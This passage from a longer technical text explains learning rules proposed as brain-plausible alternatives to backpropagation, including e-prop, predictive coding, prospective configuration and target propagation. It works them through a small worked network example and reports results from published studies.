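| Step | Input | Hidden activity | Error signal, computed backward | Eligibility trace, computed forward |
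|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The 0.18 belongs to step 1 but depends on an error that does not exist until step 3. A computer can wait for that error and then go back over its stored record, but a neuron would have to replay its own history in reverse.

The method in the last column avoids this. At each step, the synapse halves its trace, just as the neuron halves its activity, and adds the current input. The trace measures how much the present hidden activity would change if w1 had been slightly larger all along. When the error arrives at step 3, the synapse multiplies it by the trace, which gives 0.1 × 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.018. This is the same result as backpropagation's, obtained without sending anything backward in time.

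This forward method, real-time recurrent learning, is exact for any network, but it needs a great deal of memory and computation when neurons connect to one another. Changing one weight then eventually affects every neuron, so each weight needs a trace for each neuron. A network of 1,000 fully connected neurons has a million weights and needs a billion traces. Each trace also depends on the weights of synapses elsewhere in the network, so the method solves the problem of time, but its updates are not local.

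Eligibility propagation (e-prop) keeps only one trace per synapse, which tracks that synapse's effect on its own receiving neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons needs a million traces instead of a billion, and each trace depends only on local quantities. The receiving neuron's current error signal then multiplies each trace.

However, e-prop ignores effects that pass through other neurons and reach the output later. Suppose the example has a second hidden neuron, which receives 0.6 times the first one's activity one step later and feeds the output through a weight of 0.5. The output is now 0.175 and the error 0.825. Increasing w1 affects the output both directly from the first neuron and through the second, and the true gradient signal for w1 is 0.289. E-prop includes only the direct effect and gives 0.165, which is too small but has the right sign. If the second neuron's output weight were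 −1, the true signal would be −0.105 but e-prop would give +0.21, so w1 would change in the wrong direction.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 512 spiking neurons trained to control a walking robot by imitating an expert program. In simulation, the robot stayed upright in 100% of trials with e-prop, the same as with backpropagation through time. When the recurrent connections were frozen and only the output connections learned from the expert, it stayed up in about 44%. With eligibility traces and a single broadcast reward, it stayed up in only about 11%, worse than with no training of the recurrent connections. On the real robot, the e-prop network walked for three to nine seconds before falling in every trial.

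Imitation suits e-prop well because the expert supplied a correct action 50 times a second, so errors never arrived long after their causes. A task with one reward at the end would be harder. E-prop also doesn't solve the weight transport problem. The 0.72 in the example still depends on w2, so the brain would need random or learned feedback weights to deliver this signal.

Other groups are working on versions with more realistic neurons. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) derives an eligibility trace from the relative timing of spikes on the two sides of a synapse. Because a spike has no usable slope, the derivation uses the probability of spiking instead. The evidence for this trace comes from simulations, and physiologists would need to determine whether cortical synapses keep one. The Bernstein Network's *From brains to AI* (2026) describes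 the Bern group's theory, in which cortical neurons learn patterns such as speech and movement from local signals in real time.

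## Predictive coding

In the feedback schemes described so far, activity runs forward and a separate signal carries the error back. Predictive coding uses one process for both. Each layer's outgoing connections predict the next layer's activity, and when a prediction is wrong, activities throughout the network shift until the mismatches are as small as possible. The weights then change by a Hebbian rule. These weight changes are close to backpropagation's, and several papers have claimed an exact match, but the match requires extra assumptions, some of which are as hard to reconcile with the brain as backpropagation itself.

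### Value neurons and error neurons

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed the circuit in 1999 as a model of vision. Higher visual areas send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors in those predictions. The model learns without supervision, and Whittington and Bogacz note in their 2019 review that it developed features similar to those in visual cortex after training on natural images.

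Two years earlier, Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, had adapted the circuit to learning from a target. Each layer contains value neurons, which play the part of the ordinary neurons in earlier sections, and one error neuron for each value neuron. An error neuron receives excitation from its value neuron and inhibition, through the weights, from the layer before. Its activity is therefore the actual value minus the predicted one. In the small network, with h for the hidden value and y for the output value:

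- hidden error = h − w1 × input
- output error = y − w2 × h

The energy of the network is half the sum of the squared errors, which is the free energy of a simple Gaussian model. The value neurons move in whichever direction lowers the energy, and for the hidden neuron this works out as

rate of change of h = w2 × (output error) − (hidden error)

The hidden neuron's own error neuron pulls it towards its predicted value, and the output error neuron pushes it towards a value that would predict the output better. Both signals reach the hidden neuron through synapses, so the computation is local, provided that the synapse from the output error neuron has strength w2.

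To make a prediction, one fixes the input and lets h and y change. The energy then falls to zero at h = 0.5 and y = 0.4, the same values as in an ordinary forward pass. To train the network, one also fixes the output at its target.

(Whittington and Bogacz turned the hierarchy around, with the input where Rao and Ballard had the highest area. For a child learning the sounds of letters, their model covers the stretch from associative cortex to auditory cortex.)

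### Settling with the output held at 1

At the moment the target arrives, h is still 0.5. The hidden error is 0, the output error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the energy is 0.18, the same as the loss. The hidden value then starts to rise, because a larger h would predict the output better. It comes to rest where the pull and the push cancel:

h − 0.5 = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × h)

The solution is h = 1.3 / 1.64, or about 0.793. The output error is now 1 − 0.8 × 0.793 = 0.366, the hidden error is 0.793 − 0.5 = 0.293, and the energy has dropped to 0.110.

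Only then do the weights change. The synapse for w1 connects the input neuron to the hidden error neuron, and the synapse for w2 connects the hidden value neuron to the output error neuron. Each multiplies the activities on its two sides by the learning rate:

- w1 rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.293 = 0.029
- w2 rises by 0.1 × 0.793 × 0.366 = 0.029

This is Hebb's rule with an error neuron on the receiving side. The quantity that was unavailable at w1's synapse in the first section now has a counterpart in the firing of the error neuron, the cell the synapse sits on.

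At rest, the errors also satisfy the recursion from backpropagation. When h stops changing, the hidden error must equal w2 times the output error, which here is 0.8 × 0.366 = 0.293. In a larger network, the error of neuron i settles at the weighted sum of the errors in the next layer, Σₖ wₖᵢ εₖ, where εₖ is the error of neuron k. The network reaches this equality as its activities settle, without a backward pass.

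But 0.366 and 0.293 are smaller than backpropagation's 0.6 and 0.48, both by a factor of 1.64, because the hidden neuron's activity has already changed to reduce part of the mismatch. The two weight changes don't shrink equally, because the neuron sending input through w2 is now more active (0.793 instead of 0.5). Backpropagation changes w1 more than w2, whereas predictive coding changes them almost equally, and the two methods' updates point about 13 degrees apart. After one step the loss is 0.157, against 0.149 for backpropagation.

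Whittington and Bogacz tested a network of this shape, with one neuron per layer and a nonlinear activation function. The angle between the two updates shrank towards zero as the weights approached values that fit the data, because less mismatch remained. They also trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 neurons on the MNIST digits. With 20 settling steps per batch of images, predictive coding and backpropagation both ended with errors of 1.7% to 1.8% on held-out digits.

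### Getting back to 0.6 and 0.48

There are three known ways to make predictive coding reproduce backpropagation's numbers.

Whittington and Bogacz matched backpropagation's errors by assuming that the output is very noisy. Their full formula divides each error by a variance, which has been 1 up to now. If the output's variance is 100, its error neuron pushes on h a hundred times more weakly, and h settles at 0.505, barely above its starting value. The errors are then 0.00596 and 0.00477. A larger learning rate can multiply them by 100, giving 0.596 and 0.477. As the variance grows, the match becomes exact.

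Another approach, called the fixed prediction assumption, freezes the predictions at their values from the forward pass. The output prediction stays at 0.4 however the hidden value changes, so the output error stays at 0.6. The hidden value h rises to 0.98, where the hidden error, h − 0.5, equals 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The update to w2 must also use the old hidden activity of 0.5. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, used this assumption to extend the result from layered networks to any network without loops, including a recurrent network unrolled through time.

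Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues left the predictions free and relied on timing in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?*, presented at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They required that the network start from its forward-pass values, that each settling step have size 1, and that the weights into a layer change at one particular step, determined by the layer's distance from the output. In the small network, w2 changes at step 0, when the output error is 0.6 and the hidden activity is still 0.5. The hidden value then jumps by 0.48, to 0.98, and w1 changes at step 1, when the hidden error is exactly 0.48. In their simulations, the final weights differed from backpropagation's by less than 10⁻¹², which is rounding error.

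| Version | Hidden activity | Output error | Hidden error | Change to w1 | Change to w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Predictive coding, settled | 0.793 | 0.366 | 0.293 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Output variance 100, errors rescaled | 0.505 | 0.596 | 0.477 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Frozen predictions | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Special timing | 0.5, then 0.98 | 0.6 at step 0 | 0.48 at step 1 | 0.048 | 0.030 |

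### Are the conditions themselves local?

Assuming a noisy output requires no nonlocal signal, and of the three assumptions it looks the easiest for a brain to satisfy. But it requires high precision. An error neuron would have to signal 0.005 reliably, which a spiking neuron may not be able to do. Whittington and Bogacz therefore call the convergence more of a theoretical result. They doubt that brains implement backpropagation exactly and see no reason why they should. The assumption implies that almost all the variability in the world enters at the output, whereas images of letters, for example, vary in both their strokes and their pixels. With equal variances, a network that has learned to predict one quantity from another can also run in reverse, and in their simulations such a network was nearly as accurate as the best method in each direction.

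Frozen predictions are much harder to defend. The hidden neuron is firing at 0.98, so its synapse onto the output error neuron delivers 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. But the error neuron must keep subtracting the old prediction of 0.4, and the synapse must use the old activity of 0.5. Something must store both old values while the new ones are arriving, which is the stored-activities problem again.

Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, made the sharpest criticism. He proved that with predictions held fixed and a step size of 1, predictive coding computes the exact gradients of any feedforward network in as many steps as it has layers. Each layer's error stays at zero until the error from the layer above arrives, then takes its final value in a single step. Removing the idle steps leaves backpropagation, line for line. Rosenbaum calls the method "backpropagation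 with extra steps" and concludes that any neural machinery able to run it could run backpropagation directly. He adds that the fixed prediction assumption does not follow from formal derivations of predictive coding and was added to make the method match backpropagation.

That seems right, and it means the frozen version does not make backpropagation more biologically plausible. The frozen version still shows that error neurons which exchange signals only with their neighbours can come to hold the gradient, if something else supplies the forward values.

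The timed version has the right predictions but needs a clock to time the weight updates. If w1 waited one step too long in the small network, the hidden error would be 0.17 instead of 0.48, and w1 would get about a third of its proper change. If the settling steps had size 0.5, the hidden error at step 1 would be 0.24. In general, the error is multiplied by the step size once per layer, so with a step size of 0.5, a layer ten steps from the output would learn about a thousand times too slowly. Song and colleagues label the instruction to update in their pseudocode an "external control signal".

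*Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (2020) proposed a second version to remove the clock, in which a synapse changes when its error neuron goes from silence to activity. The reviews on the paper's NeurIPS page object that error neurons also become active while the network is first working out its prediction, before any target has arrived, so the synapse must somehow tell the two cases apart. One referee added that this version is, strictly speaking, no longer equivalent to backpropagation. The meta-review judged the exact method less plausible than the 2017 original. The original needs only the input, the target and enough time, whereas the exact method needs the input alone, then a wait, then the target.

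Another referee disputed that the rule is local, because in the paper's diagram the synapse ends on a summing node, while the update depends on the error neuron. This objection does not apply to the 2017 circuit, where the synapse contacts the error neuron itself.

### From equivalence to claims about the brain

Some readers of the 2020 papers reasoned that cortex uses predictive coding and predictive coding is backpropagation, so brains learn by backpropagation. If they are right, people's ability to learn from far fewer examples than machines must come from something other than a better learning rule, such as innate structure, a larger network or years of earlier learning.

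Both premises are weak, because the evidence that cortex uses predictive coding is suggestive at best and only special versions of predictive coding are equivalent to backpropagation. Millidge, whose paper prompted much of the discussion, cautioned in a public comment that predictive coding has the same weight transport problem as backpropagation and needs implausibly precise pairs of neurons. Millidge added that even if a brain can run backpropagation, it may do so as one part of a more powerful algorithm, so the equivalence would not show that brains learn only by gradient descent.

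The equivalence might still shift one's beliefs a little. Until 2017, a sceptic could correctly say that no circuit built from local Hebbian synapses approximated the gradient in a deep network without elaborate external control.

### What settling costs

Millidge and colleagues estimate that one settling step takes about as much computation as backpropagation's backward pass, and according to Rosenbaum they used 100 to 200 steps. Settling takes many steps because each one closes only part of the gap between an activity and its resting value. In the small network, with a step size of 0.1, the gap for h shrinks by about 16% per step, so h is still about 0.008 short after 20 steps. Larger steps are faster but can make a deep network unstable. In Rosenbaum's tests of ordinary predictive coding, step sizes of 0.5 and above made the activities diverge.

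He timed the variants on ordinary graphics processors. The MNIST network had five layers and the CIFAR-10 network had six, with 4.6 million weights.

| Method | Settling steps | MNIST training time | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | none | 8 s | 58 s |
| Ordinary predictive coding | 20 | 31 s | loss grew instead of falling |
| Frozen predictions, step size 0.1 | 20 | 29 s | 848 s |
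| Frozen predictions, step size 1 | one per layer | 13 s | 300 s |

Accuracy was similar to backpropagation's in every run that worked. On MNIST this was true even of ordinary predictive coding, although its weight changes in the early layers differed clearly from the gradient no matter how long the network settled. The failure on CIFAR-10 is more worrying because the network had only six layers.

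Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, derived general bounds on the running time of the main variants of predictive coding and found that none can be faster than backpropagation. They concluded that predictive coding, in its current forms, has less potential as a direct replacement for backpropagation than its advocates had supposed.

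This is a bigger problem for engineers than for brains, because a computer has to simulate settling one step after another, while in a physical circuit all the neurons change at once. An animal's circuit needs to settle while the stimulus and the feedback are still present. If each step took 10 milliseconds, 20 steps would take 200 milliseconds, which is quick enough for a child hearing the name of a letter but slow for someone returning a serve.

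Two approaches to predictive coding aim to reduce its computational demands. Incremental predictive coding updates the weights after every settling step instead of waiting for the end, which makes the method easier to run in parallel but no longer exactly equivalent to backpropagation. The other approach is to build the settling into a chip. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) pursues this approach but describes the existence of any computational advantage as still a matter of debate.

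### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the shift from 0.5 to 0.793 is the most useful part of predictive coding. Until recently, most work on predictive coding treated this shift as a defect, and the methods above are ways to suppress it. In their account, which they call prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first moves to the kind of activity it should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity follows.

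In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation lowers the weights on the path from sight to sound. Part of that path is also used to predict smell, so the bear's expectation of smelling salmon weakens too.

For example, the small network could have two outputs, sound and smell, each with a weight of 0.8 from the hidden neuron. Both outputs are 0.4. The target for smell is 0.4, so that output is already correct, and the target for sound is 0.

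Backpropagation sends the hidden neuron an error signal of 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 falls to 0.468 and the sound weight falls to 0.78. The smell weight stays the same because smell had no error. On the next visit, the predicted sound is 0.365 and the predicted smell has dropped to 0.374.

In predictive coding, the hidden value first settles at 0.360. At that value, the network would predict too little smell, so the previously silent smell error neuron becomes active at +0.112. The sound error is −0.288. The weights then change, and the smell weight rises to 0.804, which compensates for the fall in w1. On the next visit, sound is 0.384 and smell is 0.391.

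The predictive-coding step is smaller, so it is fairer to compare the directions of the two steps. Song and colleagues measure direction by "target alignment", the cosine of the angle between the actual and desired changes in the outputs. Here, a value of 1 would mean that only the wrong output moved. The value is 0.81 for backpropagation and 0.87 for predictive coding. The gain is modest in this network, which has one hidden layer, but in Song and colleagues' simulations backpropagation's alignment fell as networks got deeper, while predictive coding's stayed much higher.

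They then compared the two methods on tasks chosen to resemble an animal's situation:

- With a 15-layer network classifying images, test error fell faster under predictive coding, and the advantage widened with depth.
- When the weights changed after every single example, as an animal's presumably must, predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower final error. Backpropagation depended much more on averaging over batches.
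- When training alternated between two sets of five clothing categories, predictive coding forgot less of one while learning the other.
- When the meanings of some outputs were reshuffled at intervals, the gap in average error was particularly large.
- Predictive coding also did better with few training examples, on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, and on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks.

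The learning rate was tuned separately for each method, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But the networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with Rosenbaum's, where ordinary predictive coding failed to train at all. Differences in architecture and settings could explain this, and if so the method is sensitive to them. The batch-size result matters less to engineers, who can average over as many examples as their hardware allows.

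Lee, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks*, had reported similar gains in learning categories in sequence, learning from data where some categories are rare, and learning from a few examples. They reason that an algorithm closer to the brain should do better on tasks that people find easy. Song and colleagues attribute the gain to settling, which one can switch off, so their account is more specific and more useful.

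People cite predictive coding to support two claims, that brains could run backpropagation this way and that they do something better. The literature supports each claim with a different version of the circuit, but no single version supports both, because a version equivalent to backpropagation cannot outperform it.

### Learning about something that isn't there

Song and colleagues also looked for signs of prospective configuration in existing experiments. In one, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After a period without any force, some trials paired the red background with the push that had gone with blue. These trials changed how people compensated when the background was blue, and the change was larger than after trials that paired blue with the push that had gone with red.

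Backpropagation cannot easily produce this result because, with no blue on the screen, the hidden neuron for the blue context is inactive and its outgoing weights do not change. In a predictive-coding network, the familiar push activates that neuron from the output side while the network settles, so its outgoing weights can change. Simulations reproduced the data with predictive coding but not with backpropagation.

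A second case comes from brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded at any given time. When a choice went unrewarded and the person switched, activity related to expected reward went up, as if the failure of one option had raised the value of the other. A predictive-coding network with one hidden neuron, which represents which option is currently better, behaves the same way.

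These are good demonstrations that settling can do some inference before learning starts, but weaker evidence for a circuit of value and error neurons. The main simulations used tiny networks whose hidden neurons matched the structure of the task, although larger, fully connected networks also reproduced the stick data. Earlier Bayesian models, in which a person first infers the context and then learns about it, fit the same behaviour. The experiments favour inference before learning, but many mechanisms other than value and error neurons could carry it out.

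### One-to-one partners, symmetric weights and negative errors

The circuit asks for several things that anatomists have not found. Whittington and Bogacz list three themselves.

The predictive coding model needs a separate error neuron for each value neuron, with a one-to-one connection between them. There seems to be no evidence for such pairing in cortex, and in 2017 it was unclear whether the model would work if the connections were spread over many cells.

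The circuit also contains w2 twice. The hidden value neuron inhibits the output error neuron with strength 0.8, and the error neuron excites the hidden value neuron with strength 0.8. So predictive coding still has the weight transport problem. The problem is partly addressed because both synapses join the same two cells, so they can change by the same product of activities. Weight decay can then remove any initial difference, as in Kolen and Pollack's method. The NeurIPS meta-review called the duplicated weight unrealistic and possibly unstable.

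If the return synapse in the small network has strength 0.3 instead of 0.8, the hidden value settles at 0.645 and the hidden error is 0.145, which is half the proper size but has the right sign. If the return synapse is −0.3, the hidden error has the wrong sign. At −2, the hidden value does not settle, because each change in h enlarges the push that caused it. One of the NeurIPS referees suspected that random feedback would fail here because the resting state depends on symmetry, but the example suggests that rough symmetry is enough. It also suggests that a strong connection of the wrong sign does more harm here than in feedback alignment, where it only misdirects the learning.

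The third difficulty is representing negative errors. A neuron could signal one by firing below its baseline rate, but most pyramidal neurons have baseline rates too low to fall much further. Separate populations for positive and negative errors would avoid this problem but double the number of error neurons. O'Reilly argues against having dedicated error neurons at all.

There is also some doubt about what an error neuron would respond to. Physiologists usually look for neurons that react to surprise, and they have recorded such responses. Rosenbaum examined the errors in a 19-layer network trained to recognize photographs. For a correctly labeled picture of a triceratops, the errors were largest on the triceratops, the least surprising thing in the picture. A hidden error measures how much the output would improve if a neuron's activity changed, and that activity can strongly affect the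 output without being surprising. The errors were much larger overall when he labeled a picture "bald eagle" although the network was almost certain that it showed a carousel. So a mismatch does raise the errors, but a neuron that responds strongly to an expected object could still be an error neuron.

### Error neurons as a second stream

In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (April 2026) present a model intended to meet these objections while keeping explicit error neurons. They propose that pyramidal cells in the deep layer 5 of cortex represent values and that those in the shallower layers 2 and 3 represent errors. Values travel from area to area through one set of connections, and errors travel the opposite way through another. The two populations exchange signals within each area.

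In classical predictive coding, every area computes its own error by subtracting a prediction from a value, whereas in the new model only the target area computes a difference and the other areas receive their errors from their neighbours, as in backpropagation. Each error neuron multiplies the incoming error by the slope of its partner's activation function and passes the result to the layer 5 cells. These cells learn from the difference between the activity their inputs predicted and their actual activity. The weights change continuously, with no separate phases. A neuron's output also depends on how fast its voltage is changing, which compensates for the lag that would otherwise make settling slow.

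Changing only how strongly error neurons push on value neurons moves the model between the two regimes of this section. When the push is very weak, the values stay near their forward levels and learning approaches backpropagation. When it is strong, the values move towards the target first, as in prospective configuration.

Max and colleagues addressed the pairing problem by replacing the one-to-one connections with noisy ones, in which each cell mostly but not only contacts its partner, and learning still worked. In a network that learned to draw a digit from its label, the error was about the same with 500 or 1,000 of either value or error neurons in the hidden area. Extra value neurons helped because they add features even if no error signal reaches them, but extra error neurons helped only when there were already enough value neurons to train.

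The model kept up with backpropagation in networks of up to five areas, on tasks that required copying the behaviour of another network of the same shape. Two rival models, which construct errors in the dendrites of value neurons, fell behind with more than two areas. However, the five-area task is poor evidence about depth, because even backpropagation solved it only partly and did about as well when it trained just the last three areas.

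The other two objections remain open. The simulations set the return weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of learning them. This copy stands in for a noise-based learning rule that would have taken too much computation to run. Such a rule may well work, given the Bern group's results with SAL. The simulated error neurons can also have negative outputs, a problem Max and colleagues leave to future work.

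They found that the signs of the errors matter most. Even large random differences between value neurons did little harm, but small differences in the baseline of error neurons stopped the network from learning, because a shifted baseline can turn a small positive error into a negative one. The most obvious way to represent signed errors, firing above or below a usual rate, relies on an accurate baseline, so this unsolved problem is more serious for the model than its place on a list of future work suggests.

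The same weakness makes the model testable. If the model is right, injecting noise into layer 2/3 cells should disrupt learning much more than injecting the same noise into layer 5 cells. Blocking the connections from layer 2/3 to layer 5 should also stop an animal from improving, while leaving it able to perform what it has already learned.

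## Target propagation

Target propagation gives each hidden neuron a target, the activity it should have had, whereas feedback alignment and predictive coding give it an error. The neuron's incoming synapses then learn to produce the target activity. Because a target is in the same units as activity, feedback fibres can carry it as ordinary firing rates, and the network does not have to transmit a separate gradient.

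Yann LeCun introduced target propagation in 1986. According to Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*, his way of choosing targets was formally equivalent to backpropagation. Yoshua Bengio proposed a different way in *How Auto-Encoders Could Provide Credit Assignment in Deep Networks via Target Propagation* (2014). Each layer would have a decoder that learns to reconstruct the layer's input from its output, and these decoders would carry targets backward. Bengio conjectured that brains might assign credit this way.

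### Dividing by the weight

In the small network, the output is 0.8 times the hidden activity, and the target output is 1. The hidden target is the activity that would have produced that output, 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The actual activity was 0.5, so the hidden error is 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.075, to 0.575, and w2 rises by 0.03, as it does in backpropagation. The loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.137, compared with 0.149 for backpropagation.

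Backpropagation multiplies the output error by w2 (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), and target propagation divides by it (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75). The two results always have the same sign in this network, but their sizes can be very different:

| w2 | Output error | Backpropagation's hidden error signal | Hidden target | Target propagation's hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| −0.8 | 1.4 | −1.12 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
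| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 10 | 9.5 |

The 0.48 is the rate at which the loss changes with the hidden activity, whereas the 0.75 is the distance the hidden activity has to move to remove the error. If w2 is small, the hidden neuron has little influence on the output, so backpropagation barely changes it, while target propagation requires a very large change, and if w2 is zero, there is no target.

Gauss-Newton optimization, a standard method for minimizing squared errors, also computes a distance instead of a rate. It replaces the network with a straight-line approximation and moves to the point where that approximation has the smallest error. For the hidden activity, the distance is the gradient signal divided by w2², which measures how sharply the loss curves. This gives 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75.

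With many neurons, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each hidden activity, and let e be the output errors. Backpropagation gives the hidden layer Jᵀe, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Target propagation with exact inverses gives it J⁻¹e. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these are Gauss-Newton targets if every layer is invertible, the loss is the squared error, the steps are tiny and the network learns from one example at a time. They describe the method as a hybrid, because each layer takes an ordinary gradient step towards its target. Bengio (2020), in *Deriving Differential Target Propagation from Iterating Approximate Inverses*, reached a similar conclusion and noted that the network never has to invert a large matrix explicitly. *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021) argues that the main similarity between target propagation and Gauss-Newton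 is just that both use inverses.

Target propagation's updates differ from gradient descent's in direction as well as size. Suppose one hidden neuron feeds one output with weight 0.8, another feeds a second output with weight 0.1, and both outputs have an error of 0.6. Backpropagation's signals to the two neurons are 0.48 and 0.06, while target propagation's are 0.75 and 6. As vectors, these are 76 degrees apart. In *Difference Target Propagation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2014) prove that with exact inverses and small steps the angle always stays below 90 degrees, so the loss still falls. The guarantee weakens as the gap between the strongest and weakest routes to the output grows.

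Adding a damping constant λ to the division prevents enormous targets:

hidden error = w2 × e / (w2² + λ)

This gives 0.75 with λ = 0 and 0.48 / 1.64 = 0.293 with λ = 1. The second value is exactly the hidden error at which the predictive-coding network settled. A large λ shrinks every error by nearly the same factor, so the result is close to a scaled-down backpropagation signal. In predictive coding, the variance of the output acts as λ. This is the sense in which *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) describes settling as interpolating between backpropagation and target propagation. A recent variant for learning tasks in sequence, *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026), computes its targets with a formula of the same form, where λ reflects how uncertain the layer above is compared with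 the layer below.

### Learned inverses and the difference correction

A synapse has no more access to 1/w2 than to w2, so the inverse has to be learned. Suppose a feedback synapse of strength V runs from the output neuron to the hidden neuron. When the output is 0.4, the feedback delivers V × 0.4, and V changes until this reconstructs the hidden activity of 0.5:

change in V = η × output × (hidden activity − V × output)

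V settles at 1.25, which is 1 / 0.8. The rule uses only the sending neuron's activity and a comparison at the receiving neuron. Lee and colleagues add noise to the hidden activity during this training so that the inverse is also accurate near the activities the network has produced.

Learned inverses are never perfect, and small errors cause trouble. Suppose V is 1 instead of 1.25, and the network has already learned the task, with a hidden activity of 1.25 and an output of 1. The hidden target is then 1 × 1 = 1, so w1 falls even though the output is correct. Difference target propagation removes this problem by passing back the change in the output:

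hidden target = hidden activity + V × (output target) − V × (output)

At the starting weights, this gives 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.1. Once the output is correct, the last two terms cancel and the hidden neuron has no error, whatever V is.

Bengio's 2020 paper also proposes improving the inverse through repeated corrections. With V = 1, the first guess for the hidden target is 1, which would give an output of 0.8. Passing the missing 0.2 back through V raises the guess to 1.2, and further rounds give 1.24 and 1.248, approaching 1.25. The loop converges quickly if the learned inverse is roughly right, but each round takes time.

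The correction is essential when a layer merges signals. In the earlier example, two hidden neurons with activities of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.8 produce an output of 0, as they would for any activity they shared, so no inverse can recover the 0.5. If V's two components multiply an output of 0, plain target propagation gives both neurons a target of 0, even when 0 is the correct output. The correction keeps both targets at 0.5 in that case.

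Lee and colleagues trained networks with seven hidden layers of 240 neurons on MNIST. The method had a test error of 1.94%, against 1.86% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, with three hidden layers, it classified 50.7% of images correctly, against 53.7% for backpropagation. Rectified activation functions widened the MNIST gap, to 3.15% against 1.62%. But the method could also train a network whose first hidden layer sent only zeros and ones to the next, where the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. In a network of random binary neurons, it had an error of 1.54%, against 1.71% for a method that ignores the missing slope. Being able to train networks with binary signals is an advantage for a theory of the brain, since spikes are also all or nothing.

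However, the targets for the top hidden layer came from the gradient of the loss, because a layer of 240 neurons is hard to reconstruct from ten outputs. In the small network, the only hidden layer is the top one, so this version would be ordinary backpropagation, including its use of w2.

### When layers lose information

The difference correction makes learning stable but does not make the targets efficient. Suppose neuron p feeds one middle neuron with a weight of 1, neuron q feeds another with a weight of 0.5, and both middle neurons feed one output with weights of 1. If the output is too low by 1, the smallest change in the middle layer that corrects it raises each neuron by 0.5. Inverting the lower layer then gives targets that raise p by 0.5 and q by 1, even though q has less effect on the output.

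These changes correct the output, but they are larger than necessary. Raising p by 0.8 and q by 0.4 would have the same effect, and would give the larger change to the neuron with more influence. The original changes differ from these by −0.3 for p and +0.6 for q, and those differences cancel out at the output. So part of every weight change does nothing for the current example, and may disturb the network's answers to others.

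The problem arises because the output layer turns two numbers into one, so many hidden patterns give the same output. The natural choice among them is the one that requires the smallest change, which can be computed with a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse of a chain of layers generally differs from the product of the separate layers' pseudo-inverses. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that difference target propagation does not send Gauss-Newton targets in realistic networks, where layers differ in size, and they see this as part of the reason it scales badly.

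Their remedy is to send noise from a hidden layer to the output and back, and to train the feedback weights to reconstruct it. The feedback can then run directly from the output to each hidden layer. In networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, this reduced the error from 2.39% to 2.04%, compared with 1.98% for backpropagation. In a harder test, they froze every forward weight except those into the first hidden layer, so the network could learn only if useful signals reached that layer. The error was 10.6% with difference target propagation, 6.4% with the new training, and 4.4% with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, all the variants with ordinary layers misclassified about half the images.

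Meulemans and colleagues' method needs a separate phase for each hidden layer, in which only that layer is noisy. They doubt that a brain could coordinate this, and they call their method less biologically plausible than the one it improves on.

### The 2018 comparison

In the best-known test of these methods, Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, examined whether target propagation and feedback alignment could handle the problems that made backpropagation famous. They reasoned that the brain's learning algorithm must be powerful because people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution. By this reasoning, an algorithm that fails on hard tasks is a poor model of the brain even if its wiring looks realistic. They acknowledged the objection that a real brain has other adaptive features that could make up for a weak learning rule.

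They removed the gradient from the top hidden layer, which gave a simplified version of difference target propagation with no weight transport anywhere. They also replaced convolutional layers with locally connected ones, in which each neuron sees a small patch of the image but has its own weights, because neurons in a brain have no known way to share exact weights across the visual field. They chose architectures that suited difference target propagation, then tried 60 random settings of the learning rates and other hyperparameters for each method.

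The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong. The target-propagation results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from training the forward and feedback weights in alternation, and the ImageNet results come from training them in parallel.

| Method | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, locally connected | ImageNet, locally connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
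| Backpropagation | 1.48 | 41.32 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
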